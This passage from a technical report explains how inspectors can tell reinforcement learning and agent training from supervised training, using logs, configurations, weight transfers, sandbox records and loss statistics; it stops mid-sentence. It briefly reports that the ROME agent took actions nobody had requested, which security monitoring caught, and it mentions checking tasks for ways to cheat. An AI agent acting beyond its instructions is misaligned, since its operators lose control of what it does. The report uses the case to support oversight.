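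When the trainer and the generator take turns on the same chips, a log can record how long each phase takes. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO on 16 Huawei chips and timed the first 60 steps. Generation took 49% of the average step in a workload that reproduced the lengths of requests and answers from Microsoft's commercial model service, and 58% in a second workload with longer answers. The earlier measurements they cite range from about 70% to over 90%. Because the experiment set the answer lengths, it shows how time depends on length, but not how long a model's answers would become during real training.

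Yang and colleagues found an even wider range in eight workloads, with generation taking from 32% to 71% of the step. The lowest share came from short programming answers, which averaged 70 tokens. In that workload, training took 47% of the step, and switching between generation and training took the remaining 21%. An inspector therefore shouldn't require generation to fill most of the step. A more informative sign is that generation recurs at every step and training waits for its output.

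Yang and colleagues also built a system in which the trainer and the generator run on every chip at the same time. Its process list would show two programs per chip, with no separate generator machines and no alternating phases.

### Policy versions and staleness

Waiting for the slowest answer in a batch wastes time, so many developers use asynchronous training, in which generation and training overlap. The generator keeps producing text while the trainer computes an update, so the next update uses text from a slightly older policy. Some systems load new weights into the generator partway through an answer, so one version of the policy generates the beginning and a later version generates the end.

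The gap between the version that wrote a rollout and the version in training is its staleness. To control it, the software has to record which version wrote what. Yang and colleagues label each rollout $y$ with $b(y)$, the earliest version that wrote any part of it. If step $g$ trains version $g-1$ on a batch, the batch may contain nothing older than the limit $T$ allows:

$$(g-1) - \min_y b(y) \le T.$$

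If step 41 trains version 40 and the oldest rollout in the batch began under version 38, the staleness is 2, which is allowed only if the limit is at least 2. In the event log above, where nothing overlaps, the staleness is always 0.

Staleness limits vary widely. Chen and colleagues set a limit of 16 training steps in the two experiments for which they give one. Microsoft AI discarded rollouts more than eight generator updates old. It updated the generator every five training steps, so its limit was 40 training steps. Gholipour and colleagues report in their survey that the LlamaRL system has a lag of one step and that the VCPO method stayed stable with a lag of 128. To interpret a staleness limit, an inspector needs to know whether it is measured in training steps or transfers.

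Staleness also affects other settings, such as the learning rate. Long answers become the most stale because they take the longest to generate, and they are usually for the hardest problems. As Microsoft AI allowed longer answers, it reduced the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.0000009 to limit how far the policy moved while the model generated them.

Supervised training does not need any of this, because the target text stays equally valid however often the model changes. A developer may number the editions of a dataset, but the trainer does not need to reject an example because the model has been updated since. If the training examples carry version numbers that rise with the trainer's steps, the model was almost certainly learning from its own recent output.

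### Two probabilities for the same token

Even without staleness, the generator and the trainer compute slightly different log-probabilities for the same token. They hold the same weights but do the arithmetic in a different order and sometimes at different precision. Suppose the generator gives a sampled token a log-probability of −1.200 and the trainer computes −1.205. The ratio of the two probabilities is $e^{-0.005}$, or 0.995. Over 10,000 tokens, random errors of this size add up to about 0.5 nats, enough to change the probability of the whole answer by a factor of 1.6.

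These errors matter because the algorithm uses the ratio between the trainer's and the generator's probabilities to set how far it moves the policy. Developers therefore log the average difference between the two sets of probabilities or an estimate of their KL divergence. The KL estimate adds a third KL series to the two in PPO logs. If the generator's weights are out of date, this series reflects both the outdated weights and the differences in arithmetic.

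Some programs correct for the difference by multiplying each token's contribution by

$$w = \min\!\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{train}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{gen}}},\ 2\right).$$

A token then gets a weight of 1.5 if the trainer assigns it 1.5 times the probability that the generator did, but a weight of only 2 if the trainer assigns it three times the probability. The limit of 2 is verl's default, but the correction is off unless the developer turns it on. By default, verl also doesn't have the generator compute these probabilities, so many reinforcement learning runs will have no mismatch series.

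Other developers try to prevent the differences. MAI-Thinking-1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. A tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks are used, so Microsoft AI recorded the ones used in the generator and made the trainer use the same ones. It also recorded which unlikely tokens the generator had excluded from sampling, so that the trainer could exclude them too. A file that stores these records for every token is strong evidence of a link between generation and training, since someone who only wanted to read the text would have no use for it.

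In supervised training, people or another program wrote the target text, and the loss doesn't depend on how likely they were to write it. A team might compare its trainer with its inference engine once to find bugs, but it has no reason to repeat the comparison on new text at every step of a supervised run.

The mismatch can also disappear. In vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, developers of vLLM and of the training program TorchTitan changed both programs so that they produced bit-for-bit identical results. They tested this by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model to solve school mathematics problems. The KL divergence between trainer and generator was 0.0 throughout, and the model reached a higher reward in fewer steps than with ordinary software, but the run was 2.4 times slower.

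A reinforcement learning run can therefore log only zeros in this series, as it can for the clip fraction. The developer might also stop logging a number that never changes. But the zeros in this experiment depended on strict alternation between generating and training, which is uncommon in large runs, according to vLLM. If the generator had used older weights, the two programs would have computed different probabilities despite their identical arithmetic.

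### Other jobs that combine training and inference

Developers regularly test a model during supervised training, and they use models to write training data, so an inference engine next to a trainer doesn't prove reinforcement learning. To separate these cases, an inspector can trace the weights that go from the trainer to the inference engine and the text that comes back.

| Job | New weights reach the generator | Generated text returns to the trainer |
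|---|---|---|
| Periodic evaluation | At each test | No |
| Synthetic data from a fixed model | No | Yes |
| Repeated rejection sampling | Once per round | Yes |
| Online distillation | Every step or every few steps | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Every step or every few steps | Yes |

An evaluation system can look like a rollout system. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, reserved chips for evaluation, moved them to a separate deployment and sent it the weights from the training step it wanted to test. A supervised run could use the same arrangement, but it would normally transfer weights less often than a reinforcement learning run, and the answers would be used to compute test scores. If those answers later appear in a training batch, the evaluation system has also generated training data.

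In synthetic data generation, unlike in reinforcement learning, the generator's weights don't change however long the job runs, even though the generated text goes into training. Repeated rejection sampling does update the generator's weights, but only once per round.

Weight transfers don't distinguish online distillation from reinforcement learning. In online distillation, the student writes answers with its current weights, and a stronger teacher model computes how likely it would have been to write each token. A common signal for a token is $\ln \pi_{\mathrm{teacher}} - \ln \pi_{\mathrm{student}}$. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.2, the signal is −0.92, and the update makes the token less likely. Like reinforcement learning, the run has fresh rollouts, policy versions and regular weight transfers, and it may even use the same update, with this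 signal as the advantage. The difference is the scorer, which in plain online distillation is another language model that scores every token without checking whether the task succeeded. Whether a ban on reinforcement learning covers such a run depends on the definition, so the rule would have to address online distillation explicitly.

### Small transfers between distant clusters

Weight transfers can be much smaller than the full model, so they may not stand out to an inspector by their size. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and a generator may need updated weights every few minutes. In an example from Fireworks AI, a company that sells inference capacity, the trainer publishes a full checkpoint of 1,024 GiB from time to time and only the differences in between. The difference between successive checkpoints averaged 20.3 GiB, or 2%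 of the full size. Over 50 steps, this method reduced traffic by about 94%, which is consistent with one full copy every 25 steps.

Fireworks AI found that more than 98% of the stored 16-bit numbers stayed the same from one checkpoint to the next. A rough calculation makes this plausible. In bfloat16, the usual 16-bit format, numbers near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart. The common optimiser Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, which might be 0.000001. The trainer keeps the exact value, and the rounded copy changes only when that value crosses the midpoint between two neighbouring numbers. At any one step, this happens to about 1.6% of weights near 0.01. At Microsoft AI's highest supervised learning rate, 0.000017, the share would be about 28%. Small differences between checkpoints are therefore evidence of a low learning rate, which supervised training can also have.

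*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a way to transfer weights exactly with about a hundredth of the usual communication. A search for terabyte-sized bursts of network traffic could miss a run that uses this method. The regular timing of the transfers and the record of where they were sent are more reliable signs of reinforcement learning than their size.

Developers can also transfer weights through shared storage, without a direct connection between the clusters. For Composer 2, Cursor uploaded the compressed differences to shared cloud storage after every training step, and inference clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded them and rebuilt the weights. The storage service's access log then contains the evidence that an inspector would otherwise look for in the cluster's network records. Reading the files may require the developer's software, because Cursor has not fully disclosed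 how it encodes the differences, according to *SparseRL-Sync*.

### Rollouts bought from another company

Cursor partnered with Fireworks AI to generate the rollouts instead of running these inference clusters itself, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. Fireworks AI offers the same arrangement to other customers who bring their own trainer. *NeMo-DCR* (2026), a paper on weight transfer, cites a post by Baseten, another inference company, about managed rollouts. A developer can therefore do reinforcement learning without an inference engine appearing in its own job record.

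NVIDIA's *Reinforcement Learning*, a manual page for its Dynamo software, describes how work is divided between Dynamo and the customer's training framework. Dynamo distributes requests among inference servers, manages weight updates and records how the servers perform. The training framework keeps the rewards, environments and checkpoints, and decides which rollouts are recent enough to use. The company Cognition used Dynamo across several clusters to train its SWE-1.7 model. A developer can run Dynamo itself, but if an outside provider ran it, the records would probably be split the same way between the provider and the developer.

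The developer's records would still contain the stronger evidence, which is the rewards, the advantages, the training batches and a log of new weights being uploaded after every step or every few steps. A supervised run also saves checkpoints, but usually less often, and it does not need to send each one to an inference company.

The provider would see a customer's model change every few minutes. Gholipour and colleagues list further differences from ordinary service, where requests arrive unpredictably from many users and the model stays the same for long periods. A trainer sends its requests in large batches, asks for several answers to the same prompt and returns to the same tasks later in the run. The provider may also have to return the probability of every token. The provider could recognise this pattern without seeing a reward, although online distillation would produce much the same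 pattern.

An inspector needs matching identifiers to link the developer's records to the provider's. Fireworks AI uses checksums, short codes computed from the data, to confirm that each cluster has rebuilt the weights exactly. If both companies keep these checksums with the transfer times, an inspector can match a version of the weights from the developer's trainer to the version that generated a given set of rollouts on the provider's machines. An inspector with access only to the developer could see that text came back from outside but might not be able to confirm which model wrote it.

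## Since 2025: turns, tools and environment servers in agent training

In agentic training, an environment such as a code sandbox or a browser responds to the model during the rollout. Developers need software to run these environments, settings to connect them to the generator, and metrics to detect their failures. Records of all three are the most direct evidence that a run trained an agent.

### One rollout and its records

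Software repair is a convenient training task because a program's own tests can grade the repair. *Sandman* (2026), a paper on a service that supplies sandboxes for training, describes how a rollout works for this kind of task. Each task has a description of the fault, a copy of the code from before the repair, a set of tests and an image. The image is a stored copy of a machine's files, from which the service can start any number of identical sandboxes. The agent runs commands and edits files in one sandbox. When it stops, the trainer extracts its changes as a patch and applies the patch in a second sandbox started from the same image, where the tests determine the reward.

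An invented rollout of this kind, with a prompt of 2,000 tokens, might leave the following log:

```
time      process       event                                   tokens
10:00:00  trainer       requests sandbox, image issue-1842
10:00:30  sandbox pool  delivers sandbox a17
10:00:40  generator     turn 1: opens a source file                200
10:00:41  sandbox a17   returns the file                         3,000
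10:01:01  generator     turn 2: edits the file                     400
10:01:02  sandbox a17   confirms the edit                           50
10:01:07  generator     turn 3: runs the tests                     100
10:01:47  sandbox a17   returns an error message                   700
10:02:02  generator     turn 4: edits the file again               300
10:02:03  sandbox a17   confirms the edit                           50
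10:02:08  generator     turn 5: runs the tests                     100
10:02:55  sandbox a17   returns passing results                    200
10:03:00  generator     turn 6: ends without a tool call           100
10:03:00  trainer       sends the patch to sandbox b52
10:04:00  sandbox b52   final tests pass, reward 1
```

These lines come from several places. The sandbox service logs the request and the delivery, the inference server logs the six model calls, and the trainer's records contain the reward. Some software also collects all of this in one record per rollout. The company Prime Intellect develops verifiers, an open-source library for building environments, and prime-rl, a program that trains models in them. Prime Intellect's *Reference*, which documents an older version of verifiers, lists the fields of such a record, including the start and end of every model call and every environment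 response, the time spent on setup and scoring, the reward, any error, and the name of the condition that ended the rollout. In the example, setup took 30 seconds, the model calls 60, the sandbox's responses 90 and scoring 60. The ending condition would be `no_tools_called`, because the model's last message contained no tool call.

A single-turn rollout would have one model call and no environment responses. Even without the timestamps, two token totals can distinguish the cases. The library adds up the prompt lengths from every turn, and each prompt repeats everything before it, so the example's total is 33,200 tokens. The library also counts the tokens in the final context that the model did not write, which here total 6,000, with 2,000 from the original prompt and 4,000 from the sandbox. In a single-turn rollout the two totals are equal. The comparison is less reliable if the software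 summarises or rewrites earlier turns to save space.

The reward is again a single number, this time for six turns of work. Tunix, another training library, also calls its reward function only when the episode ends.

By default, prime-rl writes a trace of the rollouts to disk, while verl saves none. According to Prime Intellect, prime-rl's dashboard can replay the model's and tools' activity in a terminal window.

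### Settings for turns and tools

A verl configuration for the software task might contain these entries, with invented limits and file name:

```
actor_rollout_ref:
  rollout:
    multi_turn:
      enable: true
      max_assistant_turns: 50
      max_user_turns: 50
      function_tool_path: repair_tools.py
      max_tool_response_length: 8192
    agent:
      num_workers: 8
      default_agent_loop: tool_agent
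```

Assistant turns are the model's own messages, and user turns are messages from the other side of the conversation. By default, verl turns multi-turn mode off and leaves the limits on both kinds of turn empty. An empty limit means no cap, so it can't be used to tell whether a run was single-turn. The maximum length of a tool response is 256 by default, and verl cuts the middle out of anything longer, which would remove part of most source files and many error messages. A developer who has raised the maximum to several thousand has probably been training a model that reads tool output.

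The file has two possible entries for tools. `tool_config_path` points to a list of tools and their settings, and is empty by default. `function_tool_path` points to a Python file whose functions become tools. verl's *Multi-turn Rollout Support* explains that a developer can use either or both, so an inspector who finds the first one empty has to check the second. One example on the same page instead calls the list `tools_config_file` and puts it in a different part of the configuration.

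Searching for the word "agent" doesn't help identify agent training in verl configurations, because verl calls the code that runs any rollout the "agent loop" and names the default loop `single_turn_agent`. Every full configuration therefore has an agent section with eight agent workers, even for school mathematics with one answer per problem. A run with the default loop set may still use tools, because datasets can route individual examples to the tool-using loop. The reward section also has a setting for a code sandbox, but the sandbox may only score finished answers.

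In Hugging Face's library the equivalent setting is a list of Python functions:

```
trainer = GRPOTrainer(
    tools=[read_file, edit_file, run_tests],
    ...
)
```

The list of tools is part of the training script, and so is the alternative, an argument called `environment_factory`. With this argument, Hugging Face's program creates a separate environment for each rollout and offers the environment's functions to the model as tools. An inspector who receives a file of numerical settings but not the script could miss both. Simple tools, such as the manual's example that multiplies two integers, may also leave nothing in the job record because the training program can run them itself.

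The verifiers library makes the number of turns explicit. According to Prime Intellect's *Environments*, its single-turn environment is a multi-turn environment with `max_turns` set to 1. Its tool environments allow 10 turns by default. The turn limit is more informative than the environment's name, since a developer can give an environment for long tasks any name.

### The mask over tool output

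By the end of the example rollout, the context contains 5,200 tokens after the prompt. The model wrote 1,200 of them and the sandbox returned the other 4,000. Training should change how the model chooses its actions, so the update has to skip the sandbox's text. The program does this with a mask $m_t$, which is 1 for each token that the policy wrote and 0 for each token that came from outside:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_t m_t}\sum_t m_t\,\hat A\,\ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}).$$

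The mask follows from the mathematics of reinforcement learning. The probability of a whole rollout $\tau$ is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses,

$$P_\theta(\tau) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\,P_{\mathrm{env}}(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t),$$

where $h_t$ is everything that the model has seen by turn $t$. The weights $\theta$ affect only the first factor. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the gradient of every environment term is zero:

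$$\nabla_\theta \ln P_\theta(\tau) = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t).$$

Without the mask, 77% of the tokens in the example's update would be text the model had no control over. After a successful rollout, the update would train the model to recite the source file. After a failed one, the negative advantage would make the model less likely to predict the file's actual contents, even though the file didn't cause the failure.

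To build the mask, verl must identify the tokens the model wrote. It formats the conversation without the model's newest message and then with it, and sets the mask to one only for the added tokens. Conversation formats differ between models, and a mistake here can silently train the model on text that will never appear in use. verl therefore tests the formatting on a few fixed conversations before the first rollout. It skips this test for loops that handle only single turns, so a process log that reports a problem with "multi-turn boundaries" shows that the run was at least capable of training over several turns.

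The mask for the example would have six blocks of ones, one for each turn, separated by blocks of zeros. A single-turn answer normally has one block, but in the run by Khatri and colleagues, for example, the program inserted a sentence to interrupt long reasoning. If the developer masks that sentence, the answer has two blocks even though no environment responded.

Developers who train agents by imitation can also use masks, since they have the same reason to leave tool results out of the loss. Prime Intellect's supervised program trains on all of the model's messages in a conversation by default, and an optional dataset column lets the developer exclude some of them. A mask with many blocks therefore shows that the training text was multi-turn, but the inspector needs the advantages or the rollout records to tell which method the developer used.

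### Turns, tool calls and returns

The simplest metric is the number of turns per rollout, but libraries count turns differently. In verifiers, a turn is one model response plus any tool results, so a rollout with one prompt, six model messages and five tool results has six turns. verl-omni's *Rollout & Agent Loop*, from a sister project of verl for models that produce images and video, counts every message from the user, the model or a tool. By that rule, the same rollout has twelve turns, and an ordinary question with one answer has two. An inspector therefore needs to know the counting rule to interpret an average of 2 under `num_turns`.

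verl prints turn counts only for multi-turn conversations and tool-call counts only when the rollouts contain them. In its logs, the mere presence of these series is informative. Verifiers instead adds metrics according to the type of environment, as Prime Intellect describes. A multi-turn environment records turns, a tool environment adds the total number of calls and the number for each tool, and a sandbox environment adds the time spent waiting for a sandbox and running commands in it.

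Length metrics can completely hide the use of an environment. When a model uses tools, Hugging Face's program counts only the tokens that the model wrote. If the model wrote 1,200 tokens over several turns, the program would log a completion of 1,200 tokens, which looks like a fairly short single answer. The manual lists no metric for the number of turns.

RLinf and Trinity-RFT record the same thing in two other ways. RLinf has a separate group of metrics for the environment, including episode length, which is the number of environment steps before the task ends, and return, which is the sum of the rewards over those steps. RLinf's documentation is written with robots in mind, so a step may be a small movement.

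RLinf's step-level reward is easy to misread. The simulator gives 0 at each intermediate step and 1 on success, and RLinf divides the logged value by the length of the episode. If every episode lasts 40 steps and half of them succeed, the success rate and the average return are both 0.5, but the logged reward is 0.0125. If the robot later needs only 20 steps and its success rate stays the same, the logged reward doubles to 0.025. RLinf recommends following the success rate. The logged reward is still useful to an inspector because multiplying it by the episode length should give roughly the return, a relation that would be odd in a run where every rollout had one step.

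Trinity-RFT, another open-source framework, records runs, which are attempts at a task, and experiences, which are the training examples those runs produce. Its *Monitor Metrics Reference* explains that one multi-turn run may produce several experiences. If a step has three tasks with two runs each and the log counts 36 experiences, each run produced six on average. An average of one experience per run doesn't rule out agent training, since a developer can also store a whole conversation as one masked experience.

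The framework averages accuracy over the experiences in each run, then over the runs of each task, and then over the tasks. The final series, `rollout/accuracy/mean`, has the same name and range for an agent as for a model that answers school mathematics problems.

### Errors, time-outs and waiting

An environment can fail in ways that a file of target texts does not, such as when a container doesn't start, a command hangs or a website stops responding. Prime Intellect logs the share of rollouts that ended in an error and the share that came back empty, and regards a sustained rate above 5% as a sign of trouble. It also logs the share that timed out during setup, the agent's work, final processing or scoring.

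Timeouts can distort the average reward. prime-rl excludes timed-out rollouts from the training batch but includes them when it evaluates the model. Suppose 10 of 100 rollouts time out and 45 of the other 90 succeed. The training log would show an average reward of 0.50, while an evaluation with the same outcomes would show 0.45 if the timed-out rollouts earned nothing. A small gap between training and evaluation rewards may therefore come from slow environments.

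Waiting is a second cost. *Sandman* describes asynchronous training, in which a delay in one sandbox doesn't immediately stop the trainer. But a rollout that is waiting for a sandbox still takes up one of a limited number of places. With $N$ places, an average wait of $w$ and $s$ for everything else, the system completes

$$\frac{N}{w+s}$$

rollouts per unit of time. With 1,000 places and the timings of the example, a wait of half a minute and 3.5 minutes of other work, it completes 250 rollouts a minute. If the wait grows to 1.5 minutes, it completes 200.

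This gives developers a strong practical reason to measure sandbox delays. The paper distinguishes the time until the sandbox software answers a request from the time until the trainer has a usable sandbox, and a log may contain either. But time metrics are somewhat rough. According to Trinity-RFT, overlapping work makes its measurements inaccurate, and its evaluation time includes some training rollouts.

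Single-turn runs can also have errors and time-outs, for instance when a program executes the model's code to score it. Repeated environment time between model calls in the same rollout is more specific evidence of multi-turn training.

### Environment servers and sandboxes

A large agent run may involve three systems that each keep their own logs. In *Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba's report on an agentic model called ROME, the training framework ROLL requests environments and updates the policy, ROCK runs the environments in sandboxes, and iFlow CLI assembles the model's context at each turn. An inspector with only ROLL's records would have the rewards but would be missing most of what the agent did.

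In a job record, this part of an invented run might look as follows:

```
job 7310   train.py          64 GPUs
job 7311   serve_model.py   192 GPUs
job 7312   env_server.py     32 CPUs

sandbox  image        start      end        command time
a17      issue-1842   10:00:30   10:03:00   90 s
a18      issue-1842   10:00:31   10:05:12   204 s
a19      issue-1842   10:00:31   10:02:26   61 s
b52      issue-1842   10:03:00   10:04:00   60 s
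```

The environment server passes actions to the sandboxes and returns the results. prime-rl keeps a log for each of these servers, and according to a copy of its operating instructions on SkillsMP, the training logs are in `logs/envs/train`. A developer could rename that folder without changing the pattern of sandboxes. With GRPO, a group of eight rollouts needs eight sandboxes from the same image at about the same time, then another eight if the developer grades the patches in separate sandboxes.

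These sandboxes rarely need the chips that regulators tend to watch. The default sandbox in Prime Intellect's older library has one processor core, two gigabytes of memory and no GPU, and it shuts down after an hour. It starts through the company's sandbox service, so it would not appear in the job record of the developer's GPU cluster. The developer can label sandboxes, for example with the name of an experiment. If the service keeps these labels, they would help an inspector match its records to a training run.

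Agents that use websites or desktop software need a browser or a virtual machine in place of the code sandbox. The job record may list many browser processes that start and end with the rollouts. Tools for these agents often return pictures. For example, Hugging Face's manual includes a tool that takes a screenshot, which the program adds to the conversation for the model to inspect. Other environments are much lighter. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), an agent wrote sets of tools for new tasks. Each tool was an ordinary function, so it is hard to judge from a process list how complex such an environment is.

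Developers also run sandboxes for reasons other than training, such as checking that a task works before it enters a training run. Prime Intellect's library has an environment for this that starts the sandbox, applies a known correct patch and runs the tests, all without a model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a more extensive check, in which several agents attempt each task and another agent reviews their work for mistakes or ways to cheat. In the sandbox log, these attempts would look much like training rollouts, so an inspector still has to find out whether the trainer received them.

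Network and security logs can reveal agent behaviour that training metrics miss. Alibaba's developers reported that security monitoring, not the training curves, alerted them to actions by the ROME agent that nobody had requested. Reward and turn counts summarise how an attempt went, while a firewall records connections whether or not they helped with the task. How much a firewall can record depends on the sandbox. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of several reinforcement learning experiments, reports disabling network access in every container, so the agent had no connections to log.

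### The scale of published runs

Published runs differ enormously in size. *What Broke & Why* describes a small one, in which a model with 14 billion parameters trained on about 280 real software faults from SWE-bench, each in its own container, with a reward of 1 if the tests passed and 0 otherwise. The run failed, but it would still have left nearly every record of agentic training, and a rule against training agents would presumably cover failed attempts too. An inspector therefore can't require a rising reward before identifying a run as agentic training.

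*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), Nvidia's report on the model of the same name, gives the settings of a much larger run. Each batch consisted of 16 software tasks with 64 rollouts each, or 1,024 in total. The agent could take up to 200 turns and use a context of 256,000 tokens. A batch could therefore require up to 204,800 model calls, compared with 1,024 if each rollout were a single answer. Running all the rollouts at once in sandboxes of Prime Intellect's default size would take 1,024 processor cores and about two terabytes of memory. Nvidia's sandboxes may have been larger, since software projects often need more than two gigabytes of memory.

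The number of environments matters separately from the number of sandboxes, because one environment can serve many rollouts. For *DeepSeek-V3.2*, an automated process created 1,827 environments for general tasks. For software tasks, DeepSeek searched millions of GitHub issues paired with proposed fixes and had an agent turn them into runnable environments. *SWE-MILE* (2026), a paper on training software agents, traces the growth of public task collections. SWE-smith reached tens of thousands of tasks by adding bugs to real programs, and SWE-Universe showed that developers could build about a million.

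A threshold based on the number of environments would be hard to defend, because the smallest of these collections was enough for an attempt at agentic training, and developers also use large ones for supervised training. *daVinci-Env* (2026) describes OpenSWE, a collection of 45,320 container environments from about 12,800 software repositories. Its developers built it on a cluster of 64 machines, selected about 10,000 environments for their quality, and then trained models by supervised fine-tuning. That project's records would contain far more environments than the 280 in the failed run, but would not show reinforcement learning.

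An "agent environment" can be single-turn or multi-turn. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes agent environments of both kinds, which DeepSeek made from examples of its models' failures collected from employees. To determine the number of turns, an inspector has to look at the turn limit or the rollouts.

### Agent evaluations during training

Developers also test checkpoints on agent tasks during training. Common benchmarks are SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of software faults, and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Developers usually log the results as separate series. According to Prime Intellect, prime-rl puts `eval/` before the environment name and runs evaluations every 100 steps by default. Trinity-RFT uses the prefixes `eval/` and `bench/` for metrics that it computes in the same way. verl can also log the average number of turns in validation rollouts.

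A regular series of this kind suggests that the developer cares how well the model works as an agent, but it doesn't show that the model is learning from those attempts. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* describes training that included reinforcement learning in an "agentless" setting, where the model works within a fixed procedure for repairing software. This improved the model's performance both within that procedure and as an agent. Agent benchmark scores can therefore rise even if the model never acted as an agent in training.

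Supervised runs also include these evaluations, because a low loss on transcripts does not guarantee that the model can complete a task. The supervised models trained on OpenSWE, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, solved 62.4% and 66.0% of SWE-bench Verified, respectively. The developers could not have determined these scores from a cross-entropy curve.

The job record of a supervised run can look like that of a reinforcement learning run. When a developer turns on evaluations in prime-rl's supervised program, the launcher starts an inference server and an environment server for each benchmark. The trainer then sends new weights to the inference server whenever an evaluation is due. Prime Intellect notes that the trainer may sit idle while slow evaluations finish. The run has generators, environments, weight transfers and multi-turn rollouts, but the trainer still takes its text from a fixed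 dataset.

As with Cursor's evaluation system, an inspector has to check whether the rollouts return to the trainer. Timing is a weaker clue. Evaluations run every 100 steps produce bursts of rollouts with long gaps between them.

A mention of SWE-bench Verified can come from a reinforcement learning run, even though most developers use the benchmark as a test. *Sandman* reports measurements from 122 production training runs in which the benchmark's tasks produced the rewards for GRPO.

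## Which signs survive when names are changed

Training libraries give the same quantity different names, and a library may rename its metrics between versions. The table compares early and current logs from TRL, Hugging Face's library, with logs from NeMo RL and Tunix. The current names come from the manuals (Hugging Face's GRPO page, NVIDIA's *Metrics* for NeMo RL, and Tunix's *Metrics*).

| Quantity | TRL, early PPO logs | TRL, current GRPO logs | NeMo RL | Tunix |
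|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward or score | `ppo/mean_scores` | `reward` | `reward` | `rewards/mean` |
| KL to the reference policy | `objective/kl` | `kl` | `kl_penalty` | `reward_kl_penalty` |
| Entropy | `ppo/policy/entropy` | `entropy` | `approx_entropy` | `loss/entropy` |
| Share of clipped tokens | `ppo/policy/clipfrac` | `clip_ratio/region_mean` | None listed | `pg_clipfrac` |

A single program can also use two names for one number. NeMo RL logs the average reward as `reward`. If the developer has turned on telemetry, which sends measurements to a monitoring system, NeMo RL also exports it as `rl.reward.mean`. Similarly, it exports `kl_penalty` as `rl.kl.divergence`, which is more accurate because the program divides out the penalty coefficient before logging the number. Tunix, however, describes its `reward_kl_penalty` as the penalty applied to the reward. With a coefficient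 of 0.05 and a divergence of 8 nats, NeMo RL would log 8, and Tunix would log 0.4 if its description is accurate.

Some names suggest the wrong kind of training. NeMo RL adds the prefix "rl." even to measurements from supervised runs, as in `rl.sft_v2.step.duration`, because the prefix stands for the library. Tunix logs four series under `rewards/` for DPO, which trains on fixed preference pairs. An inspector who searched for "rl" or "reward" would flag both as reinforcement learning.

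Duplicate series can help an inspector work out what an unclear metric name means. Tunix has an option to send every number to two logging systems under different names. If two columns match at every step, the inspector can use the clearer name to identify the other column.

### Loss and gradient

Renaming metrics doesn't change the relations between their values, but an inspector has to compare values from the same training step. NVIDIA warns that Weights & Biases, a widely used logging service, counts log rows, not training steps. Matching series by row number can therefore pair the reward from one step with the loss from another. NeMo RL stores its own step counter so that series can be matched correctly. Some of its series also accumulate over the whole run, while others reset at each step.

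In supervised fine-tuning, as noted earlier, a cross-entropy of zero comes with a gradient of zero. Close to zero, the gradient is small. If the model gives a target token probability $p$, the gradient at the model's output for that token has a length of at most

$$\sqrt{2}\,(1-p) \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,(-\ln p),$$

which is 1.41 times the token's loss. A supervised run with almost no loss has almost nothing to send back through the network.

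A policy-gradient loss doesn't limit the gradient in this way. The GRPO log from the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero* has 48 lines, all with a loss of 0.0 and gradient norms between 0.066 and 0.125. The zeros are rounded, since the summary at the end gives an average loss of 0.0000217. This is 0.040 times the average logged KL of 0.00054. The advantages have evidently cancelled out, leaving a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04. This coefficient doesn't appear in the user's script, but an inspector could recover it by dividing the average loss by the average KL, even if both columns were renamed.

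The cancellation depends on how the program weights answers of different lengths. Take the earlier group of four, with an advantage of 1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Let the right answer have 100 tokens and each wrong one 300. On the first update, before any KL penalty, the printed loss would be:

| Weighting | Loss |
|---|---|
| Every answer equally, as in the original GRPO | 0 |
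| Every token equally, as in DAPO | 0.35 |
| Token sum divided by a constant 1,000 per answer, as in Dr. GRPO | 0.09 |

Hugging Face's manual now gives the formula with equal weight for every token, so newer logs from the same library need not show the zeros. Under that formula the loss is

$$L = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length},\,\hat A)}{\text{average length}},$$

where the covariance is positive if better answers tend to be longer. If the right answer had 300 tokens and the wrong ones 100 each, the loss would be −0.58.

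SAPO, a variant by the team behind the Qwen models, adds a complication besides length. It replaces clipping with a smooth function that has slightly different settings for positive and negative advantages. With its default settings, the example gives a loss of −0.04 even if every answer counts equally.

A negative loss is a sign of reinforcement learning whatever the metric is called, because the cross-entropy loss used in supervised training can't be negative. Tunix logs perplexity, the exponential of the loss, for both kinds of run, so a negative loss also appears there as a perplexity below 1. For example, a loss of −0.58 gives a perplexity of 0.56. A loss that crosses zero is better evidence than one that is always negative, since some programs log the log-likelihood of the text without the minus sign, which makes every value negative.

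These checks need only the loss and gradient norm at each step, recorded to enough decimal places. They can rule out plain supervised fine-tuning but can't show that the policy generated the text, because offline reinforcement learning on stored answers also combines positive and negative weights.

### Weights within a group

GRPO's advantages sum to zero over the answers to one prompt. If the program divides by the group's standard deviation, their squares also sum to the number of answers. For example, with three right answers out of eight, the squares sum to 3 × 1.67 + 5 × 0.60 = 8, or to 7 if the program uses the sample standard deviation. If every reward is 0 or 1, the advantages used as weights in a run with groups of eight can take only 15 different values, however many answers it trains on. Supervised fine-tuning normally gives every target token a weight of 1.

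To run this test, an inspector needs each answer's weight and a way to tell which answers share a prompt. A code for each prompt would be enough, so the developer need not reveal the text. Batch averages don't suffice, because PPO's whitened advantages also average zero over a batch, although they don't sum to zero for each prompt.

Ordinary settings can disturb either property. With a length penalty, the weights take many more values but still sum to zero. If the program removes some answers after computing the advantages, the remaining weights no longer sum to zero. Hugging Face's program can remove answers that reached the length limit in this way.

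DPO also satisfies the zero-sum test, in groups of two. Its gradient is

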